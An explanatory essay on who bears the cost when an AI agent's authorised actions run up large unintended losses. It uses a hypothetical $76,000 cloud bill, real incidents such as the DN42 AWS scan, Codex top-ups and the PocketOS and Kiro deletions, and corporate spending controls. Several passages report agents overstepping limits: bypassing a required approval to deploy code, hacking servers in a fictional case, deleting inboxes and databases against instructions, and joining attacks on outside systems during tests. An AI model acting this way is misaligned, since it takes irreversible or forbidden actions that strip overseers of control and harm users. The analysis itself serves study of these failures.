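# Who is accountable when an AI agent's authorised action causes a large unintended cost

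## What does it mean for an AI agent to act with authority and without review?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal. In most current agents, a large language model does the planning and uses ordinary software tools to search the web, query a database or place an order. Companies and individuals now give such agents payment details, cloud accounts and access to live computer systems, and let them work with nobody checking each step. An agent can act within the authority it was given and still run up costs that nobody intended. Employers have long had to decide who bears the cost when an employee or another human agent (a person who acts on another's behalf) spends the company's money badly. With an AI agent the question is partly new, because the agent owns nothing and is not a legal person.

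In a hypothetical case, a company's finance director lets an agent rent cloud machines, which are computers in another firm's data centre that are billed by use, for an overnight job that should cost about $3,000. An engineer writes the agent's standing instructions, which limit each order to $2,000 but set no cumulative limit on spending for the task or the night. By morning the agent has placed 40 orders of $1,900 each. Every order is within the limit, but the total is $76,000, about 25 times the estimate.

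### Authoriser, operator and agent

The finance director is the authoriser, the person or organisation that grants an agent power to spend, make contracts or change systems. The engineer is the operator, who sets the agent's standing instructions, limits and access, and who can stop it. In a small firm one person may well do both jobs. A supplier is any company that provides the model, the agent product, the tools or the cloud service under contract. The suppliers include the developer, which trained the model the agent runs on.

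Real arrangements involve more parties than this. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists nine kinds of actor, from model developers to the outsiders whom an agent harms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up the discussion paper with more than 20 members of the country's legal community. One of the nine actors configures an agent's workflows from day to day, sets its thresholds and approvals, and can pause it. This actor is very nearly the operator defined above. The paper's two examples are an internal team that serves several business units and a managed service that does the work for clients.

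These are the two usual arrangements. In the $76,000 case as told, both humans work for one company, which can question them together the next morning. Suppose instead that the finance director had subscribed to an agent run by another business, and an engineer there had chosen the $2,000 limit. The orders and the bill would be the same, but the other company would have been the one that failed to set a ceiling, and the contract between the two companies would matter a great deal.

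The roles can be hard to separate in the second arrangement. IMDA's working group tested its ideas on a fictional consumer, Alice, who uses a personal assistant agent from a fictional Company Y. Company Y designs the agent and its built-in safeguards. Alice gives it her card details, with a payment limit, and tells it to check with her before it buys anything she has not already authorised. She is the authoriser, but she has also written some of the instructions. The group briefly considered treating her as a deployer, the paper's term for an enterprise that uses an agent for its own purposes, but kept her as a user. In a case like hers, it seems more accurate to say that she and Company Y share the operator's job, each handling the limits it can set.

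"Operator" has other meanings elsewhere, which can mislead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word in its guidance on how those models should behave to mean companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. On that usage, the finance director's whole company might be the operator, and the finance director, typing in a request, would be a "user". The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An importer is therefore an operator even if it never touches an agent's settings and could not stop it.

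### Permission and authority

Permission is what an agent's accounts and credentials allow it to do. Authority is what a reasonable reader of the instructions would think the authoriser meant to let it do. For example, a company card with a $5,000 limit lets an employee buy a television, but the limit doesn't give them the authority to buy one.

With software, the gap between access and authorisation is easy to overlook because the credential is often the only thing anyone has written down precisely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is mostly about far larger dangers than an overspent budget, but its warning that a system's technical access can exceed its authorisation applies here too. It says that an assessment therefore has to cover both what people have allowed and what the system can bring about, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls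 enforce them.

Unlike permission, authority also cannot exceed that of the person who delegates it. An agent gains no entitlement of its own when someone gives it a task. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the agent is a means by which that person exercises an entitlement they already hold. A manager who may sign for $10,000 therefore cannot give an agent authority to spend $20,000, even if the agent's credentials allow it. The same paper points out that agency law, the rules on people who act for others, has long defined when a delegate exceeds their authority. Its example for AI is an agent that gathers training data for its model's provider while it is supposed to be working for a user.

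Some agents plainly exceed their instructions. A member of the IMDA group described a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to approve any such change before it went live, but he was off work and in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval requirement and put the fix into production, which it was technically able to do but not authorised to do. Alice's fictional agent goes further. When it can't reach a document with her details because the host's service is down, it hacks into the host's servers to avoid missing a booking, so it lacks permission as well as authority.

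In the $76,000 case, by contrast, each order was within the agent's authority. The agent bought what it was told to buy, for the job it was given, at a price per order that the instructions allowed. It did not hack anything or bypass any approval.

A reasonable reader of the instructions might be expected to see that a $3,000 job did not justify 40 orders, since the second order had already taken the total to $3,800. This objection has some force, but how much depends on what the instructions contained. If the engineer copied the estimate into them, a sensible human assistant would at some point have stopped and telephoned. If the estimate appeared only in the finance director's approval, the instructions limited the price of each order but not the number of orders. Even if the instructions included the estimate, it was not a spending limit, since computing jobs overrun, and nothing in them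 settled whether the agent should have stopped at the third order or the tenth. If they had also said "spend no more than $3,000 in total", the agent would clearly have disobeyed them by placing the same orders.

So each order was authorised, but whether the total was authorised is open to argument. IMDA's paper identifies a similar legal difficulty. When an agent follows its instructions, the law can look past the agent to the intention of whoever gave them. The difficulty arises when the agent departs from its instructions or carries them out in a way nobody expected. The second description fits the 40 orders well.

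Tighter permissions can bring the two closer together, though not every kind would have helped here. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that specify the allowed operations as well as the tool or dataset, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. The engineer had already done something similar by allowing only rentals below $2,000, but that permission did not limit how often the agent could repeat an allowed operation.

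### Acting without review

An agent acts without review when no human checks an action before it takes effect, as happened with all 40 orders. The closest legal definition is in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025). It defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to governments in December 2024, but it is a template and has no force until a state enacts it.

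UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the text that the definition includes the word "necessary" so that a system is not excluded merely because a human oversees it. If the engineer had watched a live list of orders all night, the agent would still have been an automated system, because its orders would have taken effect whether or not anyone was looking.

This definition describes what a system can do, whereas review applies to particular actions. The same agent might need a human's approval for an order of $5,000 and none for an order of $1,900, so calling it "supervised" or "unsupervised" explains little. One has to ask which actions a person saw beforehand, and the engineer's $2,000 limit did not require anyone to look at the smaller orders.

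Not every check of a transaction counts as review in this sense. IMDA's paper describes a hypothetical company whose agents buy goods all week while humans check the purchases once a week, after the fact. The company negotiates a contractual right to reverse any purchase within the week. Its agents still act without review, but the company can undo what they did. Such a right would suit office chairs better than computing time, which the job has used up by morning. Approval beforehand can also be a check in name only, as when a tired manager clicks "approve" 40 times. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

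Plenty of older software meets UNCITRAL's definition. A stock system that reorders paper when supplies run low acts without review, and such systems have raised few philosophical problems in decades of use. A system like this is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The Model Law also covers non-deterministic systems, whose output in a given case can be predicted only as one of a range of probabilities. According to UNCITRAL's guide, people specify a conventional program's actions in advance, but may specify only the objective for an AI system. In the invented case, the engineer specified a goal and a price limit, and the agent planned the rest, including the 40 orders.

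UNCITRAL keeps the word "autonomous" out of the Model Law because it might imply that these systems have an independent will. IMDA's paper does use "autonomy", but treats it as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome, and on whether humans approve the steps or only the result. The two positions are compatible, and neither requires the agent to have intentions. The Model Law applies only to making and performing contracts. It therefore covers renting a machine but generally not deleting a company's own database, although the idea of acting without review applies to both.

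### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* repeats the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who drank every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because he caused it. The doctors held him responsible for his actions because they did not think he was insane. "Responsible" means something different each time, but people don't notice until an answer about one kind of responsibility is given to a question about another.

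Discussions of AI agents go wrong when people use "responsible" in different senses. "The company is responsible" may mean that the orders count as the company's, that it owes the money, that it was careless, or that it must explain what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates several legal questions about every act of an agent, including for whom the agent acts, whether that person has authority to do the act, and who is liable and for how much. It warns that existing legal processes cannot answer these questions as fast as agents act. Speed matters for stopping the orders, but it matters less for settling the bill, because the company and the cloud provider will have weeks to argue. They will do better if they keep the four meanings of "responsible" separate.

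Attribution is the rule that determines whose action the agent's action counts as. UNCITRAL describes it as linking a system's output to a person and never to the system itself, which it regards as a tool without will or legal personality. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An optional article 8 deals with actions that this person could not reasonably have expected. Attribution does not by itself settle who pays, and UNCITRAL insists on keeping the two questions separate, though it grants that attribution is ordinarily the first step towards liability.

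**Who must pay?** Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss, and it can exist even when nobody was careless. An ordinary purchase creates a duty to pay the price, and strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, makes a defendant pay without proof of fault. Whoever pays first may not bear the whole loss, because they may recover some of the money from somebody else. IMDA's group discussed a scheme in which one designated company would compensate the victim at once and then seek contributions from the others in the chain.

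**Who was at fault?** A person is at fault if they fell short of the care their role called for. The engineer is the natural suspect because the cumulative limit was missing, but the finance director approved the job and could have asked what the worst possible night would cost. How to divide the $76,000 between them is a separate question. In some cases nobody may be at fault, even though the loss remains. IMDA's group examined what each actor in Alice's case controlled and what precautions would have been reasonable, and accepted that the harm could have occurred even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

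**Who must explain and repair?** Accountability is the duty, inside an organisation or in law, to explain what happened, put it right and accept consequences. People who owe no money can still be accountable. The engineer may pay none of the $76,000 but will still have to shut down the machines, explain the limits and add the missing one. Usage varies, and IMDA's paper ties "accountability" to placing liability on those who took on obligations or were at fault, and lists compensation for victims as a separate aim.

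*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and defines accountability for AI agents in terms of attribution, as a reliable path, with due process along the way, from a harmful action to a definite legal person. It is right that watching an agent is not enough, because one can observe an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. But it also treats such a path as sufficient for a legal remedy, which seems too quick. In the $76,000 case, the path is short and undisputed. The log shows 40 orders, the account belongs to the company, and everyone knows who approved the job and who wrote the instructions. The cloud provider knows whom to bill, but the company still has to work out whether it must pay the full amount, whether anyone was careless, and what the finance director and the engineer each have to answer for.

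## What has happened when agents with valid access ran up large costs?

The $76,000 night is invented, but something similar seems to have happened in May 2026 to a person known only by the screen name JertLinc. Their agent had a working key to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. In other documented cases, one agent spent a journalist's money while he was travelling, another began clearing out a researcher's inbox before she stopped it, a third deleted a company's database, and a fourth took down a small part of AWS. All of these agents used access that somebody had given them or left within their reach, but the cases differ in whether the agent also had authority for what it did.

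### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which volunteers practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a network engineer's report of what happened there. On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 posted a message, written as if by an AI agent, on the site where volunteers register their networks. The message asked an administrator to register a network so that the agent could connect to DN42 and index it. The deadline was the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

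JertLinc was both authoriser and operator. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent had full access to the AWS account and no spending limit. It could therefore rent servers without asking anyone. The only publicly known restriction in its standing instructions stopped it from writing code in shared repositories without its user's permission. The agent needed that permission to file a registration, and a volunteer told it to ask. JertLinc agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance.

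The agent then proposed to scan DN42's entire address range every hour, probing each address to see whether anything answers. It chose five AWS machines with 48 virtual processors each and a combined network speed of about 100 gigabits per second. The range is too large to scan this way at any price. One DN42 participant estimated that probing a single block of 2^64 addresses at that speed would take about a thousand years, and the range contains roughly 2^56 such blocks. Volunteers thought a server costing $5 a month would have been enough for any sensible version of the job.

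The agent rented the machines anyway and kept reminding the volunteers that the machines were sitting idle at its user's expense. JertLinc later attributed most of the bill to the agent repeatedly submitting the same AWS template. The template described the machines the agent wanted, and AWS created another set of servers and supporting services for each submission. This closely resembles the 40 orders in the invented case, except that here even the first order was a bad idea.

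Port scans are fairly common on DN42, and Lan Tian says that many participants don't object if the scanner announces the scan, lets people opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. But the agent's planned scan would have flooded small servers whose connections were at most a hundredth as fast. After seeing the plan, the volunteers tacitly agreed to waste the agent's computing budget. They set it pointless calculations and sent it to a web page of random words, which it recognised as nonsense. How much this day of time-wasting added to the bill is unknown, but if JertLinc's explanation is right, the duplicated servers account for most of the total.

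JertLinc stopped the agent after about 24 hours, when several charges had appeared on their card. The DN42 mailing list then received an emailed request for cryptocurrency donations to cover the bill. JertLinc argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The volunteers refused, since they had not sold JertLinc anything and the argument would have shifted the loss to bystanders.

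JertLinc says AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. If so, AWS gave up about 71 per cent of the price of services it had provided. InfoQ describes the reduction as negotiated, so it is weak evidence of what AWS was obliged to do. The reduction also suggests that Lan Tian meant "bankrupted" in the title as a joke.

JertLinc promised to start again with a smaller agent, a restricted key and a limit of 100 megabits per second on scanning. The speed limit would not by itself have capped the spending. The volunteers banned the agent and made a rule that only real people may take part in DN42.

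Parts of this story are open to doubt. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, points out that outsiders cannot check the original request or the donation email, because these either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post also gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another. One DN42 participant suspected a scam on the first morning, because the message did not read like an agent's and the talk of deadlines and AWS seemed odd, but he couldn't see what anyone would gain. The later request for cryptocurrency suggests a possible motive. But a fraudster would have had little reason to announce afterwards that AWS had forgiven most of the debt.

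Several people watched the exchanges on DN42 as they happened, and their accounts support that part of the story. The only evidence for the bill is the word of one anonymous person. Kelly adds that nobody knows whether JertLinc had set any spending alerts, which on AWS can arrive hours after the money is spent. The blog post says outright that there were none, but also that its author had not verified the bill.

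### A hundred small charges

A smaller loss is better documented, because the person who paid for it described it under his own name. Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex cost him just under $500 while he was travelling in Europe. He had asked Codex to revive a project after a software fault erased its chat history. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data. Whenever his credit ran out, the system bought another $5 worth, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on these top-ups, and with a poor connection abroad he was not checking the computer at home.

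Codex explained that the agent had taken the project's prompt too literally. Codex had written that prompt, so it is hard to say that Albergotti gave bad instructions in the ordinary sense, although he did let the agent act on them. He asked OpenAI for a refund through its customer service chatbot but did not get one. He blames himself for trusting an unproven technology and giving it too much access to his wallet, and he advises readers to limit the top-ups.

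In both cases the owner had asked for the work and allowed the kind of spending that followed, but had not told the agent to stop at a particular sum. Neither owner wanted the same servers built repeatedly or the same data read all month, and a sensible human assistant would have noticed the repetition. But it would be odd to say that the agent had no authority to make the first $5 purchase, or the second, and Albergotti's account doesn't show when its authority ran out. Of the real cases, these two most resemble the $76,000 night. AWS reportedly forgave most of a bill for servers that nobody needed, while OpenAI kept everything it had charged for a loop in its own product.

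### Deletions that nobody wanted

The line is clearer in the case of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. In February 2026 she let OpenClaw, an agent that can run on a user's own computer, work on her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began rapidly deleting her inbox without confirming anything, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes this and similar mishaps.

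The agent had permission to delete the emails, because the mail account accepted its deletions, but Yue's instruction had plainly withheld the authority. She had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, where it worked as intended. She later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often shortens or drops older text, which here included her instruction. A small test inbox would not have revealed this problem.

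She called it a rookie mistake. That seems a little harsh, given the test, but she had both authorised and operated the agent, so there was nobody else in either role to blame. She lost email rather than money.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a more serious deletion in April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, for system support tasks. According to ICAEW, the agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds while the founder, Jeremy Crane, watched, unable to stop it. He was overseeing the agent but not reviewing its actions beforehand, since it deleted the data without waiting for his approval.

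When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. This confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will generate a plausible account whether or not it describes the process that led to it. The rule is more useful for judging whether the agent acted within its authority. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the quoted words do not obviously cover a live database. Still, a reasonable reader told not to make irreversible changes to the code would be unlikely to think they could make irreversible changes to the customers' data. The agent therefore exceeded its authority even if it did not break the letter of the rule.

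ICAEW does not make clear who wrote that rule. If it was part of Cursor's built-in instructions, PocketOS and its supplier were sharing the operator's job, much as Alice and Company Y did in IMDA's example. ICAEW also gives no figure for the loss and mentions no compensation. Its collection includes the case of a Greek designer, known as Tassos M, who lost the contents of a hard drive after asking Google's Antigravity agent to sort some files in December 2025. He accepted part of the blame for having trusted the agent.

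### Amazon and the Kiro disruption

In December 2025, an Amazon engineer let Kiro, the company's coding agent, work on a problem in a live AWS system. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment in which the system's software runs, and part of the service was down for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, in an article subtitled *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Its sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and one of them called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

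Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The engineer had been using a role, or set of access rights, that was broader than expected. The company said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the disruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

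These accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The newspaper described what the agent did, and Amazon described why it was able to do it. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column on the dispute, reports that AWS has since confirmed the deletion itself. (ICAEW's summary, which has the engineer letting Kiro act without the requisite permissions, fits badly with Amazon's account. On that account the trouble was too much permission.)

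Amazon is right that any program running under the same role could have deleted the environment, but an ordinary tool would have done so only if somebody had told it to. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose deletion as the way to fix the problem. The broad role made the deletion possible but doesn't explain why it was attempted. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the product worked properly. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

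Whether Kiro had authority depends on what the engineer approved, which Amazon has not disclosed. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had answered. If the engineer agreed to a request to delete and rebuild the environment, the agent had authority, its plan had been reviewed, and the mistake was human. If the engineer agreed only to something vague about fixing the system, the deletion was within Kiro's permissions but probably outside its authority. The columnist thinks the vague request is more likely. This is a guess, though one of the newspaper's sources gives it some support, saying that engineers let the agent resolve the issue without intervention.

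"User error" also covers two possible errors, giving the role too much access and letting an agent work under that role. Different people may have made them. An AWS spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer had broader privileges than he or she believed, which makes the engineer's decision easier to excuse and shifts attention to whoever set up or checked the role. Amazon's public explanation doesn't divide the blame between them.

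Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval that such changes normally need. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Nobody has published an estimate of what the 13 hours cost, but there was little doubt that Amazon would bear it, since Amazon was the authoriser, operator and supplier.

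Nearly all these cases are limited as evidence of how an authoriser and an operator should share a loss, because JertLinc, Albergotti and Yue each did both jobs themselves. In the Kiro case, an organisation had divided the work between people, so the details could help answer this question, but the organisation has kept them private.

### A shop that was allowed to lose money

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

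Anthropic reported that the shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The agent bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one, and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees, who were nearly all of its customers, talked it into discounts. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. These were poor decisions, but Anthropic had authorised the agent to set prices and buy stock. It made a worse mistake when it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

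Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop, but attributed many of the failures to missing tools and instructions. In a second phase, described in December 2025, it used newer models and stricter procedures, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Before the trial began, somebody had limited how much the agent could lose in total by setting its starting balance, and a bad month cost a little over $200. JertLinc's agent arguably made no worse decisions than Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, but it was spending on a credit card rather than from a limited balance.

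### Break-ins are a different problem

AI laboratories' agents also broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The laboratories had set up the tests, but nobody had authorised attacks on the victims. Nor had the victims given the agents access, as JertLinc had by handing over the AWS key. These agents therefore clearly went too far, however a reasonable reader would have understood their instructions.

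InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill alongside a case of stolen keys. A three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers took its access keys and used them to run AI models. The keys were valid, so the attackers had permission in the technical sense, but nobody had given them authority. The comparison is fair for someone designing an alarm, because both bills grew faster than their owners noticed, but the agency had not chosen to let the attackers spend its money.

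### How often does this happen?

These cases are not enough to answer that. They became public because somebody thought they were worth reporting, and an agent renting servers to scan an impossibly large network makes an unusually good story. When an agent overspends by $60, the user complains and perhaps sets a new limit. A company that loses $60,000 has good reasons to say nothing, and the Kiro disruption became public only because people inside Amazon talked to a newspaper. So the sample probably misses many small losses and some large ones, and there is no way to tell from it how many.

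Repeated coverage can make these incidents look more common than they are. InfoQ, Kelly and *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* all describe the DN42 episode, but they rely on Lan Tian, who relies on JertLinc for the bill, so they amount to one report of one loss. Kelly's employer also sells a remedy, although he is more careful about the gaps in the record than most who have retold the story. The blog post predicts that failures of this kind will be routine by the end of 2026, which may be right, but one anonymous bill is weak evidence for that forecast.

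Calculating how often agents cause large losses would require a denominator, such as the number of agents with a payment method or the number of tasks they carried out, and an agreed threshold for a large loss. Surveys have so far measured how well companies have prepared for agents, not how many have lost money. ICAEW cites a Deloitte report in which 85 per cent of companies intended to deploy agents and only 21 per cent had mature policies for managing them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more frequent with AI tools, but it gave no counts for AI or non-AI tools, so its statement doesn't establish a rate either.

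The same selection makes it risky to infer causes. JertLinc and Albergotti had no effective limit on spending, which very likely explains why their losses grew so large, but not necessarily why they lost money at all. People with no limit whose agents behaved well have had no reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these cases how dangerous it is to go without one.

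## How do companies limit employees' spending, and who bears an honest mistake?

Most sizeable organisations control their employees' spending through a written policy, often called a delegation of authority. The board of directors starts with the power to spend and passes parts of it down, with a limit at each level. These limits determine how much an employee may spend without further approval, but not who bears the loss when an employee stays within them and chooses badly. That depends on employment law and, in practice, on what the employer thinks is sensible.

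### A table of limits

The *Contracting and Disbursement Policy* of ICANN (2026), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, took effect on 25 January 2026. ICANN's officers are the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the general counsel and anyone else the board appoints as an officer. They may commit ICANN to the following amounts.

| Who must approve | Largest commitment |
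|---|---|
| Any one officer | $150,000 |
| Any two officers | $300,000 |
| Any three officers | $750,000 |
| The board of directors | Anything above $750,000 |

The table covers oral promises as well as written contracts. It applies when ICANN takes on an obligation, not when it pays, so once three officers have approved a $700,000 contract, any one of them can approve the payments under it. The board can also approve a whole project's budget in advance. In ICANN's example, once the board has approved the budget of a $4 million project, staff can sign its two contracts without going back to the board, even though both exceed the officers' limit.

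When a commitment has no fixed price, such as renting cloud machines by the hour, ICANN lets management estimate the cost and uses the estimate to decide who must approve it. If ICANN had run the invented overnight job, one officer could have approved it based on the $3,000 estimate, and nothing in the policy would have stopped the bill from reaching $76,000. One officer could also have approved $76,000 outright, but nobody would have asked for that. The chief financial officer must report significant variances from budget to the board, so the board might have learned of the overrun later.

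Other organisations set very different amounts. At the Colorado Community College System, a purchase above $5,000 needs a director's signature, one above $10,000 a vice president's, and one above $200,000 the system president's. A member of NeuGroup, a network for finance executives, said their company's chief financial officer approves commitments above $2.5 million and its chief executive those above $20 million. The amounts alone are a poor measure of how cautious an organisation is, because a loss that would close a small charity might go unnoticed at a large manufacturer.

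US law requires public companies to have some system of this kind. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress added in 1977, requires them to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A table of limits is a general authorisation, and approval of a particular contract is a specific one. The Act defines reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs, so it does not demand certainty. It also forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent the controls. A foolish purchase that management authorised doesn't break any of these rules.

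### Passing authority down

ICANN lets an officer delegate the signing of contracts to a trusted member of staff, but the officer still decides whether to approve the commitment and remains responsible for it. The delegation must be in writing, state the types of contract, have the general counsel's approval and be sent to the other officers. The University of Saskatchewan's *Authorization and Approval* procedure requires a written sub-delegation to name the position that receives the authority, the types of contract and the maximum amount, and nobody may delegate authority that their own position lacks. HWH's internal policy, *Who can commit to spend what and when, and who to tell*, normally gives authority to a position, so whoever stands in for an absent manager has the manager's limit.

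The person who delegates keeps some responsibility, though policies differ on how much. OIST's *2.6 CEO/President's Delegation of Authority*, from a Japanese research university, makes senior executives accountable for the proper sub-delegation of authority in their units. Under that wording, the finance director in the $76,000 case could fairly defend themselves by showing that they chose a competent engineer and agreed sensible limits. The University of Delaware's *Financial and Business* policy keeps supervisors who authorise a delegation responsible for the resulting transactions, so the finance director would have to answer for all 40 orders. Neither passage requires the supervisor to repay the money.

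### Requesting, approving and paying

Many organisations also divide responsibility for each purchase among several people. The US Army's rule for government purchase cards, *2-10. Separation of Duties*, is that no one person should be responsible for an entire card transaction. Its stated purpose is to catch innocent errors as well as fraud. At CCCS, one person must initiate any purchase above $1,000 and another must approve it. ICANN officers cannot approve payments to themselves.

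The software company GitLab publishes a fuller version of the process. An employee submits a request, finance staff check that the spending is within budget, and lawyers review the contract. Finance staff and, for some purchases, executives then give final approval before one of a few authorised people signs. GitLab requires competing bids for most new spending of $25,000 or more, and its purchasing team runs the bidding for purchases above $250,000. The process takes between five days and more than three weeks. GitLab accepts urgent requests only if the employee can show that waiting would cause specific harm, and it warns that "Supplier wants it signed today" is not a sufficient reason.

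Such a process is too slow for small purchases, so GitLab doesn't require a purchase order for those under $5,000 or for spending on a corporate card. Columbia University's *Purchasing Card Policy* (2005) makes a card the preferred way to pay for most non-travel purchases under $2,500, because it saves time on small, frequent transactions.

The card's own limits then prevent some of the spending that an approver would have refused. They usually include a limit for each transaction and a cumulative limit for the month. The *Delegation of Financial Authorities* (2025) of Bicycle NSW, an Australian cycling organisation, includes a monthly limit of A$10,000. When Baylor University last rewrote its *Purchasing Card Policy*, it lowered its monthly limits to eliminate unused credit lines. This seems wise, since credit that nobody needs mainly increases the possible loss from theft or a large mistake.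 If the cloud provider had charged each order to a card with a monthly limit of US$10,000, the card would have declined the sixth one.

### Several purchases or one?

A limit on each purchase is easy to avoid. An employee who may spend up to $2,000 per purchase can buy a $9,000 machine as five parts on five invoices, and the accounts will show five permitted purchases. HWH therefore prohibits splitting a transaction to bring it under a lower authority limit.

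Other organisations add related purchases together. At Bicycle NSW, every limit is the most that a person may spend on "any one group of related transactions". Mattermost, another software company, gives the example of a project to meet a security standard, which needs software for $40,000, an audit for $20,000 and consultants for $50,000. Each purchase is below the $100,000 threshold for the chief executive's approval, but together they cost $110,000, so they need that approval. A simple check of each supplier's invoices could miss this, because the purchases could come from three suppliers, so somebody has to know that they belong to one project.

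The two kinds of rule differ when nobody is trying to cheat. HWH bans splitting purchases in order to use a lower limit, which suggests that intent matters. If the agent in the $76,000 case ordered machines one after another only because its plan called for more, it had no such intent and arguably did not break a rule of this kind. Bicycle NSW's rule would have applied whatever the motive. Under it, the engineer's $2,000 limit would have covered the whole night's orders, and the second order would have exceeded it. Since the job was expected to cost $3,000, somebody would also have had to request a higher limit before it began and choose a figure for the total.

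Small annual costs can also add up to a large commitment over a long contract. At Bicycle NSW, the board must approve any new contract that lasts three years or more, even if the annual cost is small.

### Approval after the fact

Reviewing payments afterwards catches some of what the limits miss. ICANN's chief financial officer reports periodically to a board committee on significant payments, and the committee must review the limits at least every five years. Such reviews rarely recover money already spent, but they can reveal that a limit is too high or that one department keeps placing suspiciously similar orders.

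When an employee makes a commitment without authority, the organisation can refuse to honour it or ratify it. Ratifying it means approving it afterwards, with the same effect as if the employee had been authorised from the start. US federal purchasing rules have long allowed this only if the government has received the goods or some other benefit, the price is fair, an authorised official could properly have made the contract, and money was available when the commitment was made and still is at ratification. A senior purchasing official makes the decision, rather than the employee's immediate manager, who may want to avoid embarrassment.

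When an organisation ratifies an unauthorised purchase, it accepts the obligation to the supplier but can still discipline the employee. If it refuses to ratify, whether it must still pay depends on what the supplier was entitled to believe about the employee's authority. The term "ratification" is also used when nobody has exceeded their authority. At Upper Iowa University, for example, routine spending above $100,000, such as payroll, goes to the trustees "for ratification only".

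### Who pays when the employee was allowed to decide?

An employee can follow all these rules and still waste money. Suppose a manager who may spend $20,000 without approval orders $18,000 worth of equipment that turns out not to fit the building. The company owes the supplier. Whether it can make the manager pay depends on how careful the manager was and where they work.

Employees generally owe their employer reasonable care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes this as the care, competence and diligence that people normally use in similar circumstances. It treats staying within one's authority as a separate duty. A bad result does not prove that the employee was careless. If the manager measured the room properly and the plans were wrong, the employer bears the whole loss. Legal systems differ mainly on who bears the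 loss when the employee was somewhat careless.

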